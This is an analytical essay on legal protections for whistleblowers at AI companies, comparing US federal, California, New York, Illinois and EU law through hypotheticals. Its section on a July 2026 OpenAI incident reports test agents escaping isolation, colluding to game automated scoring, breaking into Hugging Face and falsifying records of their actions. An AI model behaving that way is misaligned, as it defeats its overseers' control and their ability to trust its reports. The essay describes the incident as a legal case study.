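The False Claims Act has its own protection against retaliation, which covers employees, contractors and agents. It extends to efforts to stop a violation, so an engineer who warns her own compliance department can qualify. If her claim succeeds, she can get her job back and twice her lost pay.

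### Deceptive promises to the public

The Federal Trade Commission Act and its state equivalents forbid businesses to deceive consumers, including about security. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of these laws. Outside California, general state laws may protect reports of fraud and deceptive practices, according to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

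Prosecutors have begun to apply these laws to AI security. On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI was breaking its internal policies while repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state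 is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair point about the technology, but a weaker answer to the deception claim, which is about what the company told people.

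The complaint matters to employees even before a court rules on it. An OpenAI engineer who had seen agents leave their test environment in June, and had read the company's assurances that this could not happen, could have reported a suspected breach of the Unfair Competition Law. She would not have needed to decide whether an escaping agent was a "critical safety incident".

California also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old kind of claim that more often concerns things like pollution and does not depend on any promise. If the courts accept the argument, reckless containment of a dangerous model could be unlawful in itself in California, and far more warnings would count as reports of a violation. On a smaller scale, the FTC has long treated some security failures as "unfair" to consumers even when the company promised nothing. The failure must cause, or be likely to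 cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Theft of a company's own weights is a poor fit for that test because consumers may never be affected.

### Exporting what a thief would steal

The Export Administration Regulations require a company to get a license before sending certain technology or software abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

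In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Unless a newer control has replaced it, whether weights need a license depends mainly on where they are going and who will receive them. Older restrictions on embargoed countries, certain military uses and companies on the department's Entity List still apply to most unpublished American technology, with no exemption for weights.

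Weak security alone rarely breaks export controls, because exporting requires the company to act. A developer whose weights end up on a foreign server after a break-in has not exported them in the ordinary sense. It is different if managers give a login to a contractor on the Entity List. The regulations also restrict sharing a password while knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release of controlled technology.

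Suppose one of the two former employees who still know the shared password now works for a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, and managers know this. Leaving the password unchanged would look terrible, but it is not clearly a "transfer". An engineer who reported it would have an arguable case. She would probably depend on section 1102.5 for protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Congress passed it, has no clause against retaliation.

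### Guarding other people's data

Privacy law is the main exception to the rule that poor security is lawful, because the data concerns other people. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires covered businesses to take reasonable measures to secure the personal information they collect. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk. A company can breach either duty even if it made no promises about security and nobody has stolen any data.

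So an engineer should check what else is in the storage system. The shared password may break no law if the system holds only weights, but if it also holds customers' conversations with the model, the password is probably a violation that she can report under section 1102.5 or, in the EU, under the whistleblower directive, which expressly covers data protection.

A model's weights may contain personal data, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training material. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract names and medical details from a model, poor protection of its weights would also be a data protection problem. An engineer at the company is better placed than most people to judge whether such extraction is possible for a particular model.

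### The same password in three situations

A hypothetical listed company in San Francisco sells AI services to a federal agency. SB 53 does not apply to it. Twelve engineers share a password to the system that holds its model weights, and the system contains no personal data.

Suppose the company has not yet told anyone outside it about its access controls. An engineer writes to her manager that the controls are reckless. She is right, but the manager fires her for being difficult. Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect her, because she reported bad practice, not a violation of law. S.1792 would have protected her if Congress had passed it.

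Now suppose the company's annual report falsely tells investors that only individually authorized staff can access its weights and that it logs each person's access. Investors in an AI company may well care about this, so the engineer can report suspected securities fraud and invoke both Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 for protection. Much depends on how specific the company's statement was, because courts tend to dismiss phrases like "we take security seriously" as mere advertising. A company with careful legal advice may avoid saying anything more specific.

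Her message also has to change. Her original complaint reported only a bad password, so she needs to add that the annual report contains a false description of it.

Finally, the company wins the federal contract. To get paid, it certifies that every person with access to the system has a separate account. This false statement supports a request for public money, so the False Claims Act applies if the statement was material to the payment and the company either knew it was false or recklessly failed to check. The company would have a stronger defense if it had told the agency about the shared password and the agency had kept paying, since that suggests separate accounts did not matter much to the agency.

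The password and the risk of theft are the same in all three situations. Giving each engineer her own account the next morning would remove the risk but would not make the earlier statements true.

### Must an engineer think like a lawyer?

It is arguably too much to ask an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw to work out whether it is a securities problem, a contract problem or no legal problem at all, when she may lose her job if she gets it wrong. Lawyers can disagree about such questions for years, as they did in the SolarWinds case.

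California courts have partly addressed this problem. In 2019 an appeals court considered the case of a prosecutor who had reported what he believed were violations of the law on criminal prosecutions, without naming a specific law. Section 1102.5 does not require employees to name one, according to Beverly Hills Employment Law's *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019). The employee can also misunderstand the law. Manuel Contreras, who worked for a produce company, complained that it was violating the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The act only forbids differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and his case involved none of these. An appeals court ruled in December 2025 that section 1102.5 could still protect him, because it requires only that the employee's belief be reasonable (Ettinger, 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under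 Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*).

The employee's belief must be objectively reasonable and can't rest on a law that doesn't exist, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. The National Law Review notes that Contreras had a tenth-grade education. A court might be less forgiving of a mistake by a senior engineer who could have asked the company's lawyers.

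Federal judges have demanded more under Sarbanes-Oxley. Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, says Meta fired him after he reported serious security failures. One was that 1,500 engineers had "unrestricted access to user data", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. This is the same kind of failure as the shared password, on a much larger scale. Baig's lawsuit describes the failures as violations of Sarbanes-Oxley, including a failure to disclose security problems, according to Hendrix (2025), *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*.

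A judge nevertheless dismissed the claim in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) says she found too few facts to show that he had reported breaches of SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules, or to support the elements of securities or wire fraud. *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Kim, 2026) adds that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. The judge let him revise the complaint, and Meta has since asked her to dismiss a fourth version permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

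In September 2022, Karl Wirth, a senior vice president at Salesforce, warned a colleague that the company was about to launch a "real-time" product that would not work in real time for another nine months. Salesforce fired him two days later. According to *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026), the judge accepted that Wirth could reasonably have believed the launch would defraud shareholders, but ruled that nothing he wrote had alerted the company to that concern. To Salesforce, his warning looked like an ordinary argument about a deadline. One whistleblower lawyer told Berkman that a jury should have decided what Salesforce suspected, and the timing of the firing gives that criticism some force.

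The practical lesson of both cases is that an engineer needs to connect the flaw to the person it deceives or endangers, preferably in writing. For example, she could write, "We told investors that every engineer has a separate account, and that is false." She doesn't need to cite a statute, and citing one may not protect her.

The sales and legal departments know what the company has promised about security, but an engineer who knows about a password problem may not. She can read an annual report or a public website, but a certification to a federal agency may be in a contract file that she has no right to open. If she complains about the password without knowing of the certification, she may be describing a serious fraud in terms that no court will recognize as a report of fraud.

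## Can a danger be reported when no law has been broken?

Yes, but who can report the danger and how serious it must be depend on the law that applies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects most executive-branch employees who report a serious danger, even if no one has broken a law. New York, Illinois and Maine give private-sector workers similar protection. California does so only for certain employees of frontier developers, and only when the danger is catastrophic. S.1792, the federal bill, would cover AI workers nationwide if their employer failed to respond appropriately to the danger.

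Most of these laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", but they differ in what else they require.

| Law | Danger that counts | Reporter's belief | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees) | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable | None |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable | The employee must usually alert a supervisor before going to the government |
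| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety | Reasonable | The danger must result from a catastrophic risk |
| S.1792 (not enacted) | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Reasonable | The employer must have failed to respond appropriately |

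### How courts judge a danger

Much of the case law on this phrase concerns federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit drew on two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

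In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a Washington Post reporter that her force had too few officers. The Interior Department dismissed her the next year. The board that hears federal employment disputes ruled that the law did not protect her statement, because reasonable people could disagree about police funding. An appeals court held that the board had used the wrong test, one meant for claims of gross mismanagement, so a danger can qualify for protection even if it results from a debatable policy.

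The court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.

The case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit two years later. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court held that the law protected Chambers's statement that accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had named the road, the cause and a harm that was already happening, and her expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable. The law did not protect her for telling the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more, because a budget figure is not a danger.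 Similarly, it might not protect an engineer for disclosing confidential sales forecasts along with a warning about a model.

A danger can be reported before it causes harm. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which the board protected a man who designed body armor for soldiers. He had warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat the Army had told him to design for. An AI security engineer might make a similar complaint, for example that her company protects its model weights only against ordinary criminals when foreign intelligence services are trying to steal them.

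Many warnings about AI concern events that are unlikely in any given month but could kill thousands of people. The court treated likelihood and timing as bearing on whether a danger is specific, and severity as bearing on whether it is substantial. It did not multiply probability by harm, which would make even a one percent chance of thousands of deaths very serious. Because a danger has to be both specific and substantial, an enormous potential death toll may not make up for a vague account of how the deaths would happen.

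But the reactor example suggests that a rare event can qualify. Serious cooling failures are uncommon, and the engineer is protected because she can identify a specific fault in a particular system. An AI researcher who writes that advanced AI could end civilization is closer to the employee with a general complaint about the environment. The researcher would have a much better case if she wrote that a model had helped a novice get past the hardest steps in making a nerve agent, that the filter had missed a third of the dangerous requests, and that the model was due to be released on Friday.

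The ruling on policy disagreements could be equally important for AI. A company can describe almost any decision to release a model as a judgment about acceptable risk on which its experts disagreed. Under *Chambers*, that description would not defeat a federal employee's claim. Courts applying the same words in other laws are not bound by the decision, but they would probably consider it.

### New York, Illinois and Maine

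Since 2022, New York has protected employees who reasonably believe they are reporting either a violation of law or a danger. The former text, which *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces, protected an employee only if the employer had violated a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, "except New York", but New York is not the only exception.

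The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to allow a reasonable time for a correction, before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would conceal the problem or already knows about it and will not fix it.

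Illinois has protected reports of danger since January 1, 2025, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* took effect. The act also replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief". This appears to protect an employee whose belief is honest but not very reasonable, though a jury may doubt that a wildly unreasonable belief was honest. The current text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, also covers dangers to employees and does not require employees to tell their employer before going to the government.

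In Maine, an employee may report a condition or practice if she has reasonable cause to believe it would put "the health or safety of that employee or any other individual" at risk, according to the Maine Legislature. A danger to one person is clearly enough. LawAI says the same of New York, but that reading may be too broad, because the state's law refers to a danger to "public" health or safety.

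Members of the same team could have different protection under these laws. Suppose two engineers, one in New York and one in San Francisco, test a model together and find a serious danger that breaks no law. Both tell their manager, who fires them. The New York engineer can rely on section 740, but the San Francisco engineer has to meet the stricter test in SB 53 because section 1102.5 requires a violation of law.

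### SB 53's catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All of the harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

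- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form without a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

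The exclusion for public information makes a tester's job harder because she has to know what is already available. If a model only repeats a published recipe for a toxin, there may be nothing to report. If it also finds and corrects the mistakes in a user's attempt, it is probably providing more than public information, but the company can dispute that.

The definition covers the developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use and release, so it can apply to weak security. An engineer could argue that twelve people sharing a password to the weights creates a material risk that someone will steal the model and use it to build a biological weapon. She would need some reason to think the model could give expert-level help, such as the company's own test results. She could then report the shared password as a danger even if the company had promised nothing about passwords in its safety framework.

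An unsupervised AI agent that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone would be a catastrophic risk because the loss would exceed the $1 billion threshold. But when no law has been broken, an employee is protected only if she reports a danger to public health or safety. Unless a court reads "safety" to include the safety of people's money, a loss above the threshold would qualify only if the same event would also endanger people.

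### Is the threshold too high?

The law's requirement of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is not a serious problem in practice, although LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report. An attack that kills 49 people will usually seriously injure at least two more, which is enough to pass the threshold. Nobody can forecast deaths that precisely either. An engineer who reasonably fears that a model could help someone release nerve gas in a subway has no reason to expect 49 victims instead of 500.

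LawAI's more general objection to the number is better. AI risks are new and hard to calculate, and the uncertainty may discourage people from reporting them. An employee deciding whether to risk her job would have to guess whether a court will accept her estimate of the casualties, which New York's test doesn't require.

The list of three pathways excludes more dangers than the casualty threshold does. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft of SB 53, gave the example of a model that offers extremely effective help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. The legislature later lowered that draft's threshold of more than 100 people to 50, but conventional explosives are still not on the list. An employee's warning that a model could help someone blow up a stadium would therefore fail the test, regardless of how many people were inside.

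Cyberattacks are on the list only if they lack meaningful human oversight. LawAI reads this as excluding any attack that a human directs, no matter how large. That is right if a criminal supervises the model throughout, but the law can still cover an attack that a human only starts. If someone types one instruction and the model then spends a week breaking into hospitals by itself, there may be no meaningful oversight. The employee's protection could therefore depend on how closely a future criminal would supervise the model, which she can't know and which doesn't change the harm to patients.

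The single-incident rule has a similar effect. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, none of them large enough to count. Lawyers could also disagree about where one incident ends and another begins, especially when many copies of a model act at once.

One argument for a high threshold is that the Attorney General can investigate only so many reports, and may give more attention to a few about catastrophes than to hundreds about smaller risks. LawAI also accepts that SB 53 should produce better-informed reports, but credits this to the limit on who can report dangers, since covered employees are likely to understand the risks best. Lowering the threshold to a single death would not remove that benefit.

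A high threshold should also reduce the number of reports that contain trade secrets, but SB 53 protects secrets in other ways. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report on. If companies still worry, LawAI suggests limiting protection to reports made to a secure government office, which would guard the secrets without restricting which dangers employees can report. New York and Illinois apply a lower threshold to employers in every industry, and it is hard to see why AI companies need a higher one.

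### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The second kind of "AI violation" in S.1792 is a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature because it fills a large gap in existing law. The bill sets no minimum number of victims and has no list of pathways.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, urge Congress to remove the bill's words about the employer's response. Writing for AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, they argue that these words would require a whistleblower to establish both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. They say that no other federal whistleblower law requires this, and that courts could take years to settle what an appropriate response is because the bill does not define it. They also warn that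 a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one, and arguing that the employee had nothing to report.

The objection about the double burden is somewhat overstated. Under the U.S. Senate's text, a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief, not proof, that the company's response was inadequate. If a company answered a warning about a dangerous model by forming a committee that never met, an employee who knew this could easily meet that standard.

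Even so, the phrase could cause trouble for the first person to notice a danger. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives dangerous help with weapons, tells her manager at once, and is fired the same day. The company could argue that she had not reported an AI violation, because it had not yet had time to respond to the danger and so had not failed to. She might reply that firing her was itself a poor response, but that failure would have come after her report. New York's law would protect her first report to a supervisor.

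The best argument for the phrase is that AI companies deliberately look for dangers. A developer may test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, find that it can, and withhold the model while working on a fix. Without the phrase, the law would protect an employee who sent the test results to any member of Congress, even if the company was handling the danger properly. Those results might contain trade secrets or details that would help someone build the weapon. The phrase limits protection to cases where the company has acted wrongly, and it gives managers a reason to tell their staff how they are handling a danger.

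New York handles the same concern better. An employee there can tell a supervisor about a danger as soon as she finds it, and the company then usually gets a reasonable time to correct it before she goes to the government. The law lists the exceptions, so she can check in advance whether she has to wait. Congress could adopt this rule, or keep its own phrase and add that the first report of a danger to a supervisor always qualifies. Either would be safer than leaving courts to decide what "appropriately" means when employees' jobs are at stake.

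### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a good test of these rules because its causes were present before anyone outside the company was harmed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

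OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. This grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and investigators found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

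Wijk and colleagues caution that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the very long transcripts. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training, which OpenAI later described in a public talk. An employee who knew about those incidents would have had more than a suspicion to report.

Suppose that on July 6 an engineer on OpenAI's testing team wrote to the FBI: "This week we are testing how well thousands of agents can hack. Agents have got past our controls before, managers know why, and nobody has fixed the problem. I think they could break into another company." Suppose also that OpenAI found out and fired her.

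If she had been a federal employee, the *Chambers* factors would have helped her on timing and likelihood. The harm was days away, something similar had already happened, and she had explained the cause. She could not have named Hugging Face as the victim, but Chambers did not have to identify a specific victim either, such as the next driver to crash. She might well have lost on severity, because the examples that the court cited involved physical harm, such as toxic residue and exploding mines, and the break-in is not known to have injured anyone. She could have warned that the agents might reach a hospital or a power grid, but that harm would have looked more speculative.

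She would have faced the same doubt about public safety in New York and Illinois. In New York she would also have had to show that she had told a supervisor and allowed time for a fix, or that an exception applied. Her statement that managers knew the cause and had not fixed it would have helped her show this. Illinois would have been easier because she would have needed only a good-faith belief and would not have had to warn her employer first.

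SB 53 would probably not have protected her. Her warning fits two of the three pathways, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company rarely does that much harm. She could have argued that hundreds of cooperating agents might do far more damage than one, but OpenAI could have replied that almost nobody expected them to cooperate. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, would support that reply, although an outsider's surprise in August is weak evidence of what an engineer on the testing team knew in July. SB 53 also does not protect warnings that a critical safety incident might happen, as LawAI notes.

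S.1792 would have suited her best, if Congress had passed it. It covers dangers to national security, and agents that can escape and break into other companies' systems are easier to describe as a danger to national security than to public health. The bill also refers to dangers that AI "may pose", which suggests that she would not have had to show that an attack was likely. OpenAI could have answered that isolating the agents was an appropriate response. She could have replied that she knew the isolation had failed before and that managers had not fixed the cause. If she had written only that the agents were dangerous, she would not have described a failure to respond to the danger.

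## Who is protected, and to whom may they report?

In California, a safety engineer, a recruiter and a contractor could send the state's Attorney General identical letters about a dangerous model and have different legal protection. If the danger could be catastrophic but breaks no law, SB 53 probably protects the engineer, because assessing such dangers is her job, but it does not protect the recruiter. If the letter also describes a crime, section 1102.5 protects both the engineer and the recruiter. Neither law clearly protects the contractor in either case.

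The address on the letter matters too. If all of them sent it to a newspaper, none could rely on those laws.

### Which employees does SB 53 cover?

According to LawAI, SB 53 protects all employees who report violations but only covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

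It is unclear how direct the responsibility has to be. A broad reading of the definition covers most people whose work touches on safety or information security, while a narrow one could cover only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

The uncertainty is worst for people who come across a danger by accident. A programmer who maintains the training software might notice in a log that the model has given good advice on making a nerve agent. Assessing that risk is not her job, so on the narrow reading she has no more protection than the recruiter. Her best option may be to check whether the same facts reveal a violation, such as a safety test that the company promised in its published framework and then skipped.

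A notice from the company may also indicate whether she is covered. In the text that FindLaw publishes, SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. If she receives an individual notice, the company will find it hard to argue later that she was not covered. She may still be covered without one, because the company's opinion does not settle the question.

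### Why contractors have no protection under SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The legislature removed the other three groups, leaving employees, in amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. When the newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, why it had changed, he said he could not recall the details.

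Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protections unfairly. He also said that AI companies worried about their trade secrets and bad publicity.

The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit who receives reports than to limit who makes them. A contractor who tests a model already knows secrets about it, and she can leak them whether or not the law protects her. If the law protected her only when she reported to the Attorney General, she would have a reason to go there instead of to a journalist.

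Leaving out contractors also excludes some of the people most likely to find a danger. LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, but it makes many exceptions for professional services. The False Claims Act does cover contractors, so she has more protection if she learns of fraud on a federal contract.

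### Evaluators and former staff under S.1792

S.1792, the federal bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Former staff need protection because a company can still hurt them after they leave, as OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity showed. The bill would forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. SB 53 does not mention canceling equity.

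The bill leaves a gap in protection for researchers at outside evaluation organizations such as METR. Gitau and colleagues point out that they may discover that a developer has published only its flattering test results or has misled a regulator. But they have no job or contract with the developer, and their own organization may be testing the model under an unpaid partnership. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so the developer is not their employer.

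The bill would give outside evaluators some protection. If a METR researcher told the FBI about a developer's AI violation, the bill would stop METR from firing her for it, because the violation does not have to be her own employer's. But it would not stop the developer from cutting off her access to the model or asking METR to take her off the project. It also would not protect her for telling the developer's head of safety, the obvious first step, because it covers internal reports only to people who work for the reporter's own employer.

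Gitau and colleagues propose replacing "covered individual" with "covered person", which would include anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or safety information about it. They would also extend "employer" to any organization that can influence the person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them. An evaluator could sue in federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department did not suit her case.

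Congress has fixed a similar gap in coverage before. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. In 2010 Congress extended the act's protection to employees of subsidiaries.

The proposal could discourage developers from working with outside evaluators. Developers usually admit evaluators voluntarily, and they might begin fewer partnerships if ending one could lead to a lawsuit. Required testing would reduce this problem because developers could not turn evaluators away. Apart from the audits that Illinois will require, though, most evaluations will still depend on the developer's consent.

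### The permitted recipients

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to insiders who can correct a problem and to officials who can investigate it. The table shows which insiders and officials qualify under California's two laws and the federal bill.

| Recipient | Section 1102.5 (violations of law) | SB 53 (catastrophic danger) | S.1792 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
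| A colleague with power to investigate | Yes | Only if the colleague is also a covered employee | Yes |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| A federal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it regulates or enforces the law |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| A member of Congress | Doubtful, though testimony to an inquiry counts | Doubtful | Yes |
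| An outside evaluator, a journalist or the public | No | No | No |

California employees should be able to find a list, posted at work, of those to whom they may report violations of law. Employers have been required to display this information since January 2025, and can do so by posting the California Labor Commissioner's Office's model notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*.

It is easier to choose the wrong recipient when reporting a catastrophic danger. A covered employee might take her concern to a company lawyer who has the power to investigate it. But the lawyer may have no responsibility for safety incidents, and so may not be a covered employee. In that case, SB 53 might not protect her unless he has authority over her. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told the same lawyer about a violation of law.

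SB 53 also allows reports to "a federal authority" without defining the phrase. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, and LawAI both doubt that it includes a member of Congress. A company might therefore be free to punish an employee for warning a senator, though she could send the same warning to a federal agency. Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. This ambiguity matters less, because SB 53 lets covered employees use a hotline that California's Attorney General runs, and the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

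No American law in the table protects an employee for confiding in an outside evaluator, even one already testing the company's models. This gap is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, because one of them said he had been told the problem was how they communicated with METR.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law's duties. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. Since it may not know who the reporter is, it needs a two-way channel, such as a mailbox the reporter can open with a code.

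At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint. It does little for urgent complaints, because a model due for release on Friday may be in use for months before the directors hear about the problem. An employee worried about the release should also tell someone who can stop it.

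LawAI believes that section 1102.5 protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation, because the people who run it have the power to investigate. But the company might not give every employee access. Limiting access to covered employees would also weaken anonymity. If nine people can use the channel and a report describes an experiment that two of them ran, their manager could easily guess who wrote it. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter.

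Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. A worried employee with weak evidence can therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim if the company identifies and fires her. Applying the good-faith test to both would be a simple fix. The law also does not define a "reasonable" process, and LawAI warns that employees may not trust one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

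The statute that created the Attorney General's hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI slightly overstates the case when it says that the channels to state officials have no confidentiality requirement. The Attorney General must also protect covered employees' confidentiality in the annual summaries of their reports, which begin in January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A caller has less assurance of confidentiality between the initial review and the annual summary, when an agency may need to question her employer.

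### Going to the press

Private-sector employees in the United States usually lose whistleblower protection when they go to the press, because the statutes list who may receive reports and do not include journalists. Boeing fired two auditors who had told the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about what they considered weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because a news story could bring the problem to the attention of Congress and regulators, which the Act lists as permitted recipients. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2011.

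Security is a good reason to treat the press differently from agencies. An agency can check a report privately, while an article about a shared password could reach a thief before the company changes the password. This argument is much weaker if officials have known about the problem for months and done nothing.

Federal employees have more freedom to choose whom they tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally allows them to disclose information to anyone unless it is classified or a statute forbids its release. Teresa Chambers, the police chief who warned of accidents on a parkway, spoke to a reporter, and the law protected that warning. In the private sector, the National Labor Relations Act protects many employees who speak out together about pay or working conditions, even to a journalist, but a warning that an AI model endangers the public usually doesn't concern those subjects.

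Some AI researchers take their concerns directly to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Someone who resigns can no longer be fired but usually still has to keep the company's secrets. A public warning is much safer for the person giving it if it contains only opinions and already public facts, but it is then harder for readers to check.

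Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. European law already has a similar rule.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It requires each member state to protect people who learn of a breach through their work. These include employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and staff of a company's contractors and suppliers.

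The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of a report. LawAI considers this important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive protects the reporter's employer as well. If an evaluator's employee reported a developer, the directive would prohibit the developer from canceling the evaluator's contract in retaliation, but S.1792 would allow it.

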